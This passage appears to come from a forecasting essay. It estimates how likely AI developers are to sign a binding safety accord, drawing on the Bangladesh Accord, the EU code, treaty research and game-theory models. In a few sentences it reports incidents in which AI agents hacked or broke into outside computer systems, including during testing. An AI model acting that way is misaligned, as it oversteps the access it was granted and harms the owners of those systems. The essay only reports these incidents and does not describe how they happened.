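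The rise from two signatories to forty seems to have come mostly from the disaster and the pressure that followed it. Changes to the contract explain little of the rise. Both versions provided for independent inspections, published results and binding arbitration. The unions did make concessions in the second version, dropping a duty to move orders from a failed factory to another one in Bangladesh and giving companies more ways to pay for repairs. But they also lengthened the programme from two years to five, at the companies' request, and did not weaken enforcement.

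Reinecke and Donaghey describe that pressure after interviewing 29 people involved. The Swedish shop workers' union approached H&M's management, and H&M knew that the Clean Clothes Campaign was preparing a large campaign against it. Unions also used their existing relationships with H&M and its competitor Inditex to play the two companies off against each other. This account may give campaigners too much credit, because 16 of the interviewees came from unions or campaign groups and only six from brands. But the dates broadly support it, since the fire at Tazreen, which also killed over a hundred people, led to no signatures.

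### The arbitration clause and Gap's objection

Clause 5 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) made the contract binding. A dispute went first to a steering committee with three union seats, three company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, and a court in the losing company's home country could enforce the award.

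The arbitration clause was poorly drafted. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out that the clause named no governing law, legal seat or arbitration rules. If a company had refused to arbitrate, the unions would have had no obvious court in which to compel it.

The unions used the clause twice, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They filed claims on 8 July and 11 October 2016 against two fashion brands, whose names are still confidential. Both sides agreed to hold the cases in The Hague under standard United Nations rules, which filled the gaps in the clause. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, one in December 2017 and the other in January. IndustriALL, one of the two unions, reported that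 the second brand agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 to a union fund.

So the arbitration clause had consequences, although no tribunal ever ruled that a brand had broken the contract. The first settlement came about 18 months after the first claim. That delay matters little for building repairs, but it would be far too long for an AI accord, because a developer could release a model and replace it with a newer one before the arbitrators decided whether the developer should have waited.

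Gap objected to this clause more than to the inspections. In mid-May 2013 it offered to sign immediately if the unions changed how disputes reached the courts, according to Reuters' *Gap looks for changes to how disputes resolved in courts*. It described itself as "six sentences away" from agreement in Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013). Its chief executive later told shareholders they should care about a contract with "unlimited legal liability and risk", according to FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers' Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*. The Accord capped each company's contribution to running costs at $500,000 a year but did not limit what it might owe for repairs or under an arbitrator's award. The unions refused to amend the Accord.

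In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and 15 other North American companies launched a rival scheme, which became the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also provided for inspections and training, but the companies controlled it. The International Labor Rights Forum complained in *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart/Gap Plan a Sham* that the companies were not obliged to pay for repairs. The Alliance nevertheless described its terms as legally binding, so a forecaster has to check who can enforce an agreement rather than rely on the label.

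If a binding accord and a softer pledge are both on offer, an AI developer that wants to look responsible could likewise sign the pledge instead. The White House Accord already exists and could easily serve as that pledge.

### Counting the companies that didn't sign

Lists of signatories leave out the companies that could have signed and didn't. Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, therefore used American customs records to identify 1,356 entities that had imported clothing from Bangladesh, then checked which had joined either scheme.

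| Importers in the customs data | Accord (binding) | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Based in the United States | 9 | 23 |
| Based elsewhere | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 29 |

Only one entity, Fruit of the Loom, joined both schemes. About 96% of the importers joined neither, so even the softer scheme attracted very few. But most of the importers were obscure, and nobody was campaigning against them. The core five are all famous, so the better comparison for them is among companies that joined at least one scheme.

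By that measure, 9 of the 31 American entities that joined at least one scheme accepted the binding one (29%), compared with 15 of the 21 based elsewhere (71%). Ahlquist and Mosley's statistical model shows a similar pattern after controlling for import volume, stock-market listing and whether a company dealt directly with consumers. An American headquarters made an importer 85% less likely to sign the Accord but had no clear effect on whether it joined the Alliance.

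The 29% is probably too low for American companies as a whole, because the customs data cover only firms whose shipments the researchers could trace. In the two schemes' lists for March 2017, 23 American companies had signed the Accord and 24 the Alliance, a binding share of about 50%. The extra signatories may include suppliers of university clothing. Student campaigners had pressed universities to write the Accord into their licences, and that pressure was also why Fruit of the Loom signed it in November 2013 after first joining the Alliance. The lists also include companies that took nearly four years to sign, whereas developers in the model question have at most one year.

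The two schemes differed in enforcement, cost and control, so a company that preferred the Alliance might have been avoiding arbitrators, unions or repair bills. Gap's statements suggest that arbitration mattered a great deal, but they don't show how many other companies would have signed the Accord if the unions had dropped the arbitration requirement. Some might also have signed if the Alliance hadn't existed, in which case binding terms alone would deter fewer companies than these shares suggest.

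Companies that had already operated under the contract were less wary of it. In January 2018, just after the second settlement, only 60 companies had signed the renewed accord. More than 190 eventually did, compared with 220 signatories in July 2015. The fall of about 14% only roughly measures departures, because companies also joined and left for other reasons, but enforcement clearly didn't deter most of them. AI developers might resist a first binding accord much more than its renewal.

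### Depth against participation

Political scientists have studied the same problem in treaties between governments. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that many treaties ask for little that states wouldn't have done anyway. It offers this as a reason why states obey most of their treaties even when nobody enforces them, as other scholars had observed. It defines an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, so the more enforcement the agreement needs.

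Adding duties to a binding accord therefore seems to reduce participation. Each added duty is more than some potential member would accept, and enforcement prevents that member from signing and then ignoring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers would delay each release by at most 2, 5, 15, 20 and 30 days.

| Required delay | Developers that sign | Total days of delay |
|---|---|---|
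| 2 days | 5 | 10 |
| 5 days | 4 | 20 |
| 15 days | 3 | 45 |
| 20 days | 2 | 40 |
| 30 days | 1 | 30 |

A convenor asks for two days of testing to get as many signatures as possible, or for 15 to get as much testing time as possible, accepting that two developers will stay out. Forecasters therefore need to know which goal the convenor has. If every developer signs, it may be only because the drafters asked for very little.

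Von Stein tested the first half of the argument in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states promise not to restrict certain payments abroad. She built a statistical method to separate the effect of the promise from the hidden conditions that lead states to make it. She found that the promise had little effect of its own and that the states that made it were largely those already inclined to comply, much like the developers that had published safety frameworks before promising to do so at Seoul.

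The evidence for the second half is weaker. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and colleagues examined how separate features of depth related to the number of states that joined more than 200 global environmental treaties. More specific obligations were associated with lower participation, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement provisions were not. Provisions for settling disputes and assisting members were associated with higher participation.

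If this carried over to companies, most of the discount would come from what the accord requires and little from the arbitrator. It might carry over, because a developer that expects to keep its own promise benefits from a clause that makes its rivals keep theirs. But I hesitate to rely on treaties here, mainly because Gap accepted most of the obligations and refused the dispute clause. States also rarely face large damages under environmental treaties, and the governments that write them tend to include only the enforcement that likely members will tolerate. That selection would hide some of enforcement's deterrent effect.

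### When a statute already imposes the duty

Depth also depends on what the law already requires. If a statute makes every developer publish its risk assessments, an accord that repeats this duty is shallow even if its wording is strict.

The EU has gone furthest toward binding terms. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models and ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The four developers that signed the code in 2025 did so a year before the Commission could fine them under these rules, and all four were still listed as signatories a month after its powers began.

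American law requires less. California's SB 53 makes a large developer publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report on each new frontier model at release. It doesn't limit risk or require outside approval of a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so the state can enforce part of a company's own policy, although the company still writes it. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties, including prompt reporting of serious incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the model question's period begins. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. There is no national equivalent. Opponents blocked a federal bill on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the White House Accord.

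One view is that these statutes make an accord unnecessary, because governments that can impose a duty don't need to ask for signatures, and companies that already answer to several regulators have little reason to add an arbitrator. There is some support for this view in the history of the Bangladesh Accord. Unions turned to a private contract partly because the government enforced its own safety rules badly, and when the Accord's first term ended in 2018, officials argued that their regulators could take over.

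The other view is that statutes encourage signing, because a developer that already does the required work can sign with little extra burden and may want one text that satisfies several governments. The EU code is the most direct support for this in the record. The statute came first, the Commission offered the code as an easier way to comply, and four of the core five signed. Companies could also agree on a text first and legislators adopt it later. Mondaq suggests that the White House Accord might develop this way, with regulators adding standards for auditors' independence and testing methods.

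Both views can be right, because they concern different parts of the forecast. New laws may lower the chance that an accord opens for signature but raise the chance that a developer signs if it does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they cut the first chance from 20% to 10% and raise the second from 40% to 70%. The developer's overall chance of signing then falls only from 8% to 7%.

The second effect depends heavily on how much the accord overlaps with existing statutes. An accord built on SB 53's reporting duties would require almost nothing new of the core five. An accord that gave an outside body 30 days to test each model and the power to stop its release would go well beyond any of the American duties described here, so the existing statutes would hardly make it easier to comply with. I expect statutes to reduce the discount only slightly for accords of this second kind, which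 are the ones most people care about.

### A range for the discount

The evidence gives four rough estimates of the discount.

| Comparison | Rate for softer text | Rate for binding text | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, core five, counting xAI | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| EU code, core five, full signatures only | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Bangladesh, American companies on the schemes' own lists | 100% | 50% | 50% |
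| Bangladesh, American importers in the customs data | 100% | 29% | 71% |

The softer rate in the Bangladesh rows is 100% because they include only companies that joined at least one scheme, and we assume each would have signed a non-binding text if that had been the only one available. Some of the Accord's supporters might have refused a weak text on principle, but probably not many.

A defensible range is 20% to 70%, with a central estimate of 45%. The range excludes the zero from the EU code because that result depended on a statute that bound everyone and rewarded signatories. The central estimate is a judgment, set slightly below the Bangladesh figures because those companies had a rival scheme to join and developers may not.

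| Starting point for voluntary texts | 20% discount | 45% discount | 70% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (US government backs the accord) | 72% | 50% | 27% |
| 40% (US government isn't involved) | 32% | 22% | 12% |

These are the average chances that one of the core five would sign if the accord opens. The central estimate implies between two and three signatories with American backing and about one without it.

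More arithmetic won't narrow the range much, because the EU rows come from five decisions about a single text and the Bangladesh rows come from a different industry. In that industry, a safety duty raised costs but didn't delay a company's most important product, so the discount for AI developers could exceed 70% if a rival outside the accord were ready to release first. Public pressure could reduce the discount by just as much. Two companies signed nearly the same contract in the thirteen months before the Rana Plaza collapse, and about forty signed in the month after it.

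The wording of an actual draft would help more. If the draft capped damages and mostly repeated duties in SB 53 or the EU code, a discount of 20% to 35% would be reasonable. If it let an outsider stop a release and left liability open, and developers could sign a softer pledge instead, the forecaster should start with a discount of at least 60%.

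## Judging one developer's willingness to sign

An average signing chance of 50% across five developers could mean that all five are undecided, or that two are eager and three are hostile. To forecast a single developer, a forecaster can start with that developer's own signing rate for voluntary texts, apply the discount for binding terms, and then adjust for evidence about the company.

### Adjusting in odds

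The last step is easier in odds than in percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p), and p = odds / (1 + odds)

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. If a piece of evidence doubles the odds, they become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 67%. The same evidence would raise a 90% chance only to 95%. Adding the same 17 percentage points to 90% would give 107%, which is impossible.

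The multiplier is the chance of seeing the evidence if the company would sign, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company would refuse. For example, if 60% of willing companies and 30% of unwilling ones publicly call for mandatory rules (these numbers are invented), such a call doubles the odds that a company would sign. If 55% of unwilling companies make the same call because it's good publicity, the multiplier is only about 1.1.

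Multiplying these numbers is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent. OpenAI's security incidents probably helped prompt its call for regulation, so a forecaster who doubled the odds for each would count much of the evidence twice.

The adjusted voluntary rates are 83% for Anthropic and OpenAI and 67% for Google and Meta. For xAI, 60% is fairer than the earlier 50% because it leaves out the 2023 commitments. These rates mix texts that the US government backed with one that it didn't. Multiplying each developer's odds by four for an accord with US backing, and dividing them by four for one without it, gives the core five averages of 91% and 41%, close to the earlier starting points of 90% and 40%.

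For Google, a probability of 67% is odds of 2 to 1. American backing raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the central discount of 45% reduces that probability to 49%.

| Developer | Voluntary rate | Starting chance, US backs the accord | Starting chance, US isn't involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83% | 52% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 52% | 31% |
| Google | 67% | 49% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 49% | 18% |
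| xAI | 60% | 47% | 15% |

With American backing, the five start almost level, so evidence about each company has to do most of the work of telling them apart.

### Evidence that should move the estimate

A delayed release matters most to a company that depends on selling access to its newest model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. A company's recent conduct also gives some idea of how much delay it can tolerate. Israel National News reported that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models in September 2026 and decided against releasing one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that already delays releases by choice loses less by promising to do so, but it still loses some control, because under a binding accord someone else can decide that it should have waited.

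Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, makes a binding duty riskier for the developer. Anyone may then hold a copy, so if a test later reveals a danger, the developer can't withdraw the model as it could if the weights were private. It also can't easily estimate what it might owe in damages. An accord that exempted open models would remove this obstacle to signing, but it would not cover the releases that nobody can reverse.

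Exposure to EU and state law should raise the odds slightly, because a developer that already does the work those laws require would have less to add under an accord. On 9 September California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI systems, as The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reported. An accord could use the evaluators that qualify under that framework. But all of the core five face broadly similar laws, so this exposure does little to distinguish them.

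A leader's words deserve more weight when the leader controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, and Elon Musk dominates xAI, so either man's opinion is close to company policy. Either man could also reverse his company's position quickly.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Standard. Lawyers preparing an offering would dislike a contract with unlimited damages, as Gap's lawyers did, and might ask for a cap or postpone signing until after the sale. But investors may also worry about a disaster or a sudden new law, and an accord could reassure them. A forecaster who doesn't know which worry is stronger should not change the odds because of a planned offering.

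A company that needs federal contracts or permits has good reason to sign what the administration supports and to avoid what it dislikes. At the White House in September, Trump praised "self-policing" as an alternative to more regulation. The factor of four already accounts for most of the effect of dependence on government, so the estimate needs a further adjustment only if a company is unusually dependent.

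### Which firms join voluntary programmes

Recent incidents are harder to interpret. A company whose AI agents have broken into someone else's computers has more to gain from looking responsible, but also more to fear from an inspection. Research on the chemical industry gives some idea of which matters more.

During the 1980s Americans lost confidence in chemical companies, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It included more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets and required no outside checks. When researchers studied it a decade later, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

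King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic emissions reports that factories file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, so a firm counted as dirty only if it emitted more than similar firms. To measure how well known each firm was, they asked business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

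In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the programme. Larger, better-known and dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were firms in more polluting branches of the industry. The study's coefficients imply that being one standard deviation dirtier would have raised a firm's odds of joining by a little over 40%, taking a firm with a 9% chance to between 12% and 13%. The same firm's chance would have been about 46% if every student had recognised its name instead of none.

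Members then improved no faster than non-members. In one model they improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant once the model allowed for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox also warn that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

They suggest that poor performers joined because they had the most to gain. These firms could learn from others, and after an accident they could point to their membership as proof that they took safety seriously. This protection works only while outsiders can't tell which members perform badly.

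The safest developers therefore won't necessarily be the first to sign, and a signature on an unchecked text is poor evidence of safety. The core five are all well known, so fame doesn't distinguish between them. If AI companies behave like chemical companies, a serious incident might raise the odds of signing a soft pledge by roughly 40%. A binding accord with outside testing would probably attract developers that expect to pass, because the tests could expose a weak developer instead of protecting it. For a binding accord, the multiplier for an incident should therefore be close to 1, or slightly higher if the test results stay confidential.

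A voluntary programme may also become stricter after companies join. The chemical industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification by 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes King's later conclusion that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure and third parties checking compliance. AI developers' lawyers may expect the White House Accord to become stricter too, particularly as the administration is considering turning it into law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that signed the Accord despite that possibility has shown a little more willingness than its voluntary terms suggest.

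### How well statements predict signatures

OpenAI has made the clearest public call for binding rules, which shows that its earlier opposition was not fixed. On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and it had lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

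Supportive statements can also mislead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the committee was attacking politicians for policies that OpenAI had begun to endorse. He also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now lists both laws among the measures the company supports, and Brockman signed the White House Accord on its behalf.

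On 15 September, Zuckerberg argued that every developer has its own reasons to make its models safe and can slow down without waiting for the others. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) described this as pushing back against a coordinated slowdown. Two weeks later, he signed the Accord with his competitors. His post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in English, had also called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said that Meta already worked with them in several areas. The Accord asked for an outside auditor, so he was agreeing to something he had just praised. His comments on outside evaluation were better evidence that he would sign than his general view of coordination.

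The Paris Call in November allows a cleaner comparison, because the companies had stated their views on regulation beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked for tighter regulation, signed it, while Meta, which had argued that existing incentives were enough, did not. All three had signed the White House Accord in September, so their attitudes to regulation made no difference when the text left each company in charge of its own controls. Those attitudes may matter more when a text gives authority to outsiders, as a binding accord would. This evidence comes from one text and three companies, so a general statement for or against regulation should change the odds by no more than about half.

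Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, on the speed of AI development. Their endorsements deserve little weight of their own, because signing a letter creates no duty and both companies had expressed similar concerns elsewhere. They also can't help a forecaster judge which of the two is more likely to sign an accord.

Support for a law is also weaker evidence than it appears. A law binds a developer's competitors too, while an accord binds only those that sign it, so a developer could sincerely want a law and still refuse to sign an accord. An announcement about whether it will sign a particular text is far more reliable. Four of the core five said they would sign all or part of the EU code, Meta said it wouldn't, and all five did what they said. Once a developer makes such an announcement, it should replace most of the calculation.

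### The core five

Anthropic deserves the largest upward adjustment. It signed the whole EU code, which the voluntary rate doesn't include, and it already supported tighter regulation when OpenAI changed its position. On 9 September it also disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing. Its planned share offering, however, is a reason to expect it to bargain hard over damages. Together, these factors make a multiplier of 2 reasonable.

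OpenAI's position is now close to Anthropic's, but it is newer. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI's requests include evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. Lehane's own post is less specific. In it, Lehane asks for common testing and independent assessment, and the only evaluation described as a requirement is one that OpenAI applied to its Astra model before wider internal use. Lehane also proposes that frontier developers write shared standards "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop. This is close to proposing an accord, although Lehane calls it a voluntary effort that would complement legislation.

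OpenAI has kept to this position since September. When King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, said developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress", IT-Online reported. Critics close to the White House suspect OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect them from smaller competitors. If the critics are right, OpenAI may be even keener to sign, provided its main rivals have to sign too. But OpenAI has a record of reversals, so a multiplier of about 1.5, smaller than Anthropic's, seems right.

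The evidence on Google is more balanced. It signed the whole EU code and agreed to government testing in May 2026, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord in person. But it did not join the Paris Call. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the Dumfries House Principles in December because they look "beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation, according to Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026). He was speaking at a reception for the principles, which impose no duties, so his remark is almost no evidence of whether Google would accept an arbitrator. Google's multiplier should stay at 1.

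Meta is the only one of the five that refused the EU code outright. This is the best single piece of evidence about any of them, because the code was binding and dealt with safety. In his September post, Zuckerberg argued that developers already face significant liability if their models cause harm. That fits the refusal, since someone who thinks existing liability is enough has little reason to volunteer for more. He also agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's history of publishing weights also makes signing riskier for it.

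However, Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, so it can accept the kind of delay an accord might require. It seems to object to outsiders deciding when it must wait. A multiplier of 0.5 reflects this objection, but would be too low for an accord that let each developer choose its own evaluator.

xAI is the hardest to judge. It accepted the safety chapter of the EU code while attacking the rest, which is a good sign for an accord that deals only with safety. On the other hand, its published safety policy had no conditions for halting development, unlike the other four companies'. SpaceX, its owner, sells rocket launches to the US government. That dependence makes American backing especially important to xAI. Since these considerations roughly cancel out, its multiplier is 1, with more uncertainty than Google's.

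| Developer | Multiplier | Chance of signing, US backs the accord | Chance of signing, US isn't involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 69% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 1.5 | 62% | 40% |
| Google | 1 | 49% | 18% |
| xAI | 1 | 47% | 15% |
| Meta | 0.5 | 32% | 10% |

These chances apply only if an accord opens for signature, and they assume that each developer decides independently of the others. The adjustments mainly change which developers are expected to sign. The expected number of signatories rises only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6 with American backing and from 1.1 to 1.3 without it.

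The multipliers are judgments, and a reasonable forecaster could pick different ones. If Anthropic's were 1.5 instead of 2, its chance of signing with American backing would fall from 69% to 62%. Raising the discount for binding terms from 45% to 70% would lower it much more, to 44%. So it makes sense to read the draft accord closely before spending much time on the chief executives' statements.

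### Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The same procedure applies to other developers, but the judgment about which government matters has to change. Microsoft's voluntary rate is 67%, the same as Google's, and it signed the whole EU code. But it left the White House meeting without signing and then joined the Paris Call. Washington's support seems to affect Microsoft less than it affects the core five, so the factor of four is probably too large. Applying only the discount gives a starting chance of 37%.

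Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call. It is a French company, so support from the French government or the EU probably affects it the way US government support affects an American company. Its 50% voluntary rate means odds of 1 to 1. For an accord with European backing, multiplying those odds by four gives 80%, or 44% after the discount. For an accord that only the US government supports, a better estimate comes from dividing the odds by four, which gives 20%, or 11% after the discount. Mistral's open models don't justify a lower figure, since they didn't keep it from signing the Paris Call.

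Lists of who signed Western commitments are a poor guide to the Chinese developers, which have mostly signed their own industry's text instead. A binding accord would make them answerable to a court, arbitrator or regulator that might be foreign, and they are unlikely to accept that without their government's approval. China did not sign the Paris Call. Until Beijing endorses a text, a forecaster could reasonably give DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu each a less than 5% chance of signing. If Beijing did endorse one, several of them might sign in the same week.

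## How one developer's signature changes the others' choices

The core five would watch one another, so one developer's signature could make the others more or less likely to sign. The estimates so far leave this out because they treat each developer's decision as independent. Suppose Anthropic signs an accord that delays every release by 30 days. Signing then becomes less risky for OpenAI, because one of its closest rivals would face the same delay. But staying out also becomes more attractive, because OpenAI could sell a newer model than Anthropic's for a month and still benefit if the tests prevented an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry.

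### When staying out pays

In 1983 the economist Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues defined a price cartel as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett applied these two conditions to treaties between polluting countries. A group of signatories that meets both conditions is a self-enforcing coalition.

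A version for AI developers needs only a few invented numbers. Each signature gives every developer a benefit of 1, whether or not it has signed, because a tested model is less likely to cause an accident that hurts them all. Signing costs the signatory 2.5 in delay and legal risk. Members keep to the accord only while it leaves them better off than having none. If n developers sign:

signatory's net gain = n − 2.5

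outsider's gain = n

| Signatories | Each signatory nets | Each outsider gets | Does the accord last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | No, the signatory does better without it |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | No, both do better without it |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | No, a member that leaves gets 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | (none) | No, a member that leaves gets 4 |

An accord with three signatories is self-enforcing. If one left, the remaining two would each lose 0.5 under the accord and would abandon it, so the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth developer would get 1.5 by joining but gets 3 by staying out.

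The five developers gain a total of 7.5 if three sign and 12.5 if all five do. The model doesn't determine which three sign. Each developer would rather stay out and gain 3 than sign and gain 0.5, so all five have a reason to wait for others to sign first. An accord that could keep three members might therefore have none for months.

Oddly, a higher cost of signing leads more developers to sign. If signing cost 4.5, no accord with fewer than five members would last, so all five would sign, for a net gain of only 0.5 each. If it cost 1.5, only two would sign. Barrett similarly concluded that large treaty coalitions hold mainly where they achieve little more than countries would have achieved without them. The answer of three signatories follows from the invented cost, so it doesn't support the earlier estimate of 2.6.

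The model assumes identical developers that know all the numbers and can leave whenever they like. If the accord had no exit clause, the calculation would matter only when they decided whether to sign. The model also leaves out competition for customers. Suppose each outsider takes business worth 0.5 from every signatory. With three signatories and two outsiders, each signatory loses 0.5 overall, so the accord fails. With four signatories, each gains 1 overall, so four is the smallest number of signatories that can sustain an accord. The fifth developer has even more reason to stay out than it did without competition, because it gets 6 outside the accord and 2.5 inside. Competition therefore makes it harder both to start an accord and to get the last developer to sign.

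### When signatures spread

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter asked why some crowds riot while very similar ones don't. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. A developer's signing threshold is likewise the number of other signatories it wants before it signs.

Suppose developers A to E have signing thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. A signs without waiting for anyone. B needs one signature, so it signs next, which gives C the two it needs. C's signature brings the total to three, so D and E both sign.

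If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, A still signs, but B and C each wait for a second signature, and the accord ends with one member. The average threshold has risen only from 1.8 to 2. Each of the four developers that didn't sign would have done so if two or three others had, but an observer who saw only the result might conclude that all four opposed the accord.

This model also simplifies by assuming that thresholds stay fixed, that everyone can see who has signed, and that another signature never makes a developer less willing to sign. Here, D signs once it sees three signatures, whereas a fourth developer in the coalition model would stay out. Which outcome is more realistic depends on why D was waiting. If it feared losing customers to rivals with no duty to test, each signature reduces that fear. If it mainly wanted a safer industry, the three signatories already provide that without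 its help, so it may stay out.

An accord that requires only a short testing period probably works more like Granovetter's model, in which each actor joins once enough others have, because a developer that doesn't sign would gain only a few days on those that do. A long mandatory delay would give that developer a much larger lead, so the temptation to stay out should be stronger.

### Minimum-participation clauses

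A minimum-participation clause can make the accord succeed in the case where it failed. Suppose the accord binds nobody until three developers have signed. B, whose threshold is now 2, can sign when only A has, because the accord won't bind B unless at least two others sign. C can sign for the same reason. The accord then takes effect with three members, and D and E sign because three others have.

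The entry-into-force clause has to require the right number of signatures. Requiring two would fail because it guarantees B and C only one partner each. Requiring four would work, and so would requiring five if every developer is willing to sign under some condition. If E would never sign because it objects to arbitrators, requiring three or four would still produce an accord with four members, but if five were required, the accord would never take effect.

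In the coalition model, a clause requiring five signatures looks even better, because each developer would choose between 2.5 with an accord and 0 without one. But the threat to abandon the accord is hard to believe, because the fifth developer would know that if it refused, the other four could each net 1.5 by deleting the clause and going ahead.

Developers can get a similar effect without a minimum-signatory clause by making conditional commitments, for example by announcing that they will sign if two named rivals do. Neither approach helps win over a developer that dislikes the duty itself. The first version of the Bangladesh Accord needed four signatories to take effect and had only two when Rana Plaza collapsed.

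Such clauses also make the count in the model question harder to interpret, because it includes signatures on accords that have not yet taken effect. A developer that expects the minimum never to be reached can sign for the publicity with almost nothing to lose. A high minimum should therefore attract more signatures, but each one is weaker evidence that the developer accepts the duty.

### What makes cooperation easier

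Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five factors that make it easier for AI companies to develop responsibly in the expectation that others will too. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Their factors correspond fairly closely to terms that drafters could put in an accord or events that could help it along:

- High trust between developers. Outside evaluators could raise it by confirming that a rival really runs its tests.
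- High shared gains if everyone cooperates, such as customers who are more willing to rely on AI.
- Low exposure for a developer that cooperates when others don't. A minimum-participation clause or a cap on damages would reduce this exposure.
- A low advantage from exploiting others' cooperation. A shorter delay leaves an outsider less to gain.
- High shared losses if nobody cooperates. A serious accident would make these losses easier to imagine.

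Askell and colleagues analyse a pessimistic case in which companies care only about profit, several are close together in the race, and being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They don't believe companies care only about profit, and they point out that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader. If being first matters less than AI developers think, correcting that belief would help an accord. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not estimate how much any factor matters.

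Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, put commitments into a mathematical model of a race. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. In each round a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster by a factor s. If it skips them, it runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. For a short race with a very large prize, the results depend on two boundaries:

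safety is better for the developers together if p > 1 − 1/s

developers end up choosing safety without any agreement if p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are risks of 33% and 78%. Below 33%, fast development is better for each developer and for the group. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make them careful. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if both were safe, but each has an incentive to skip precautions.

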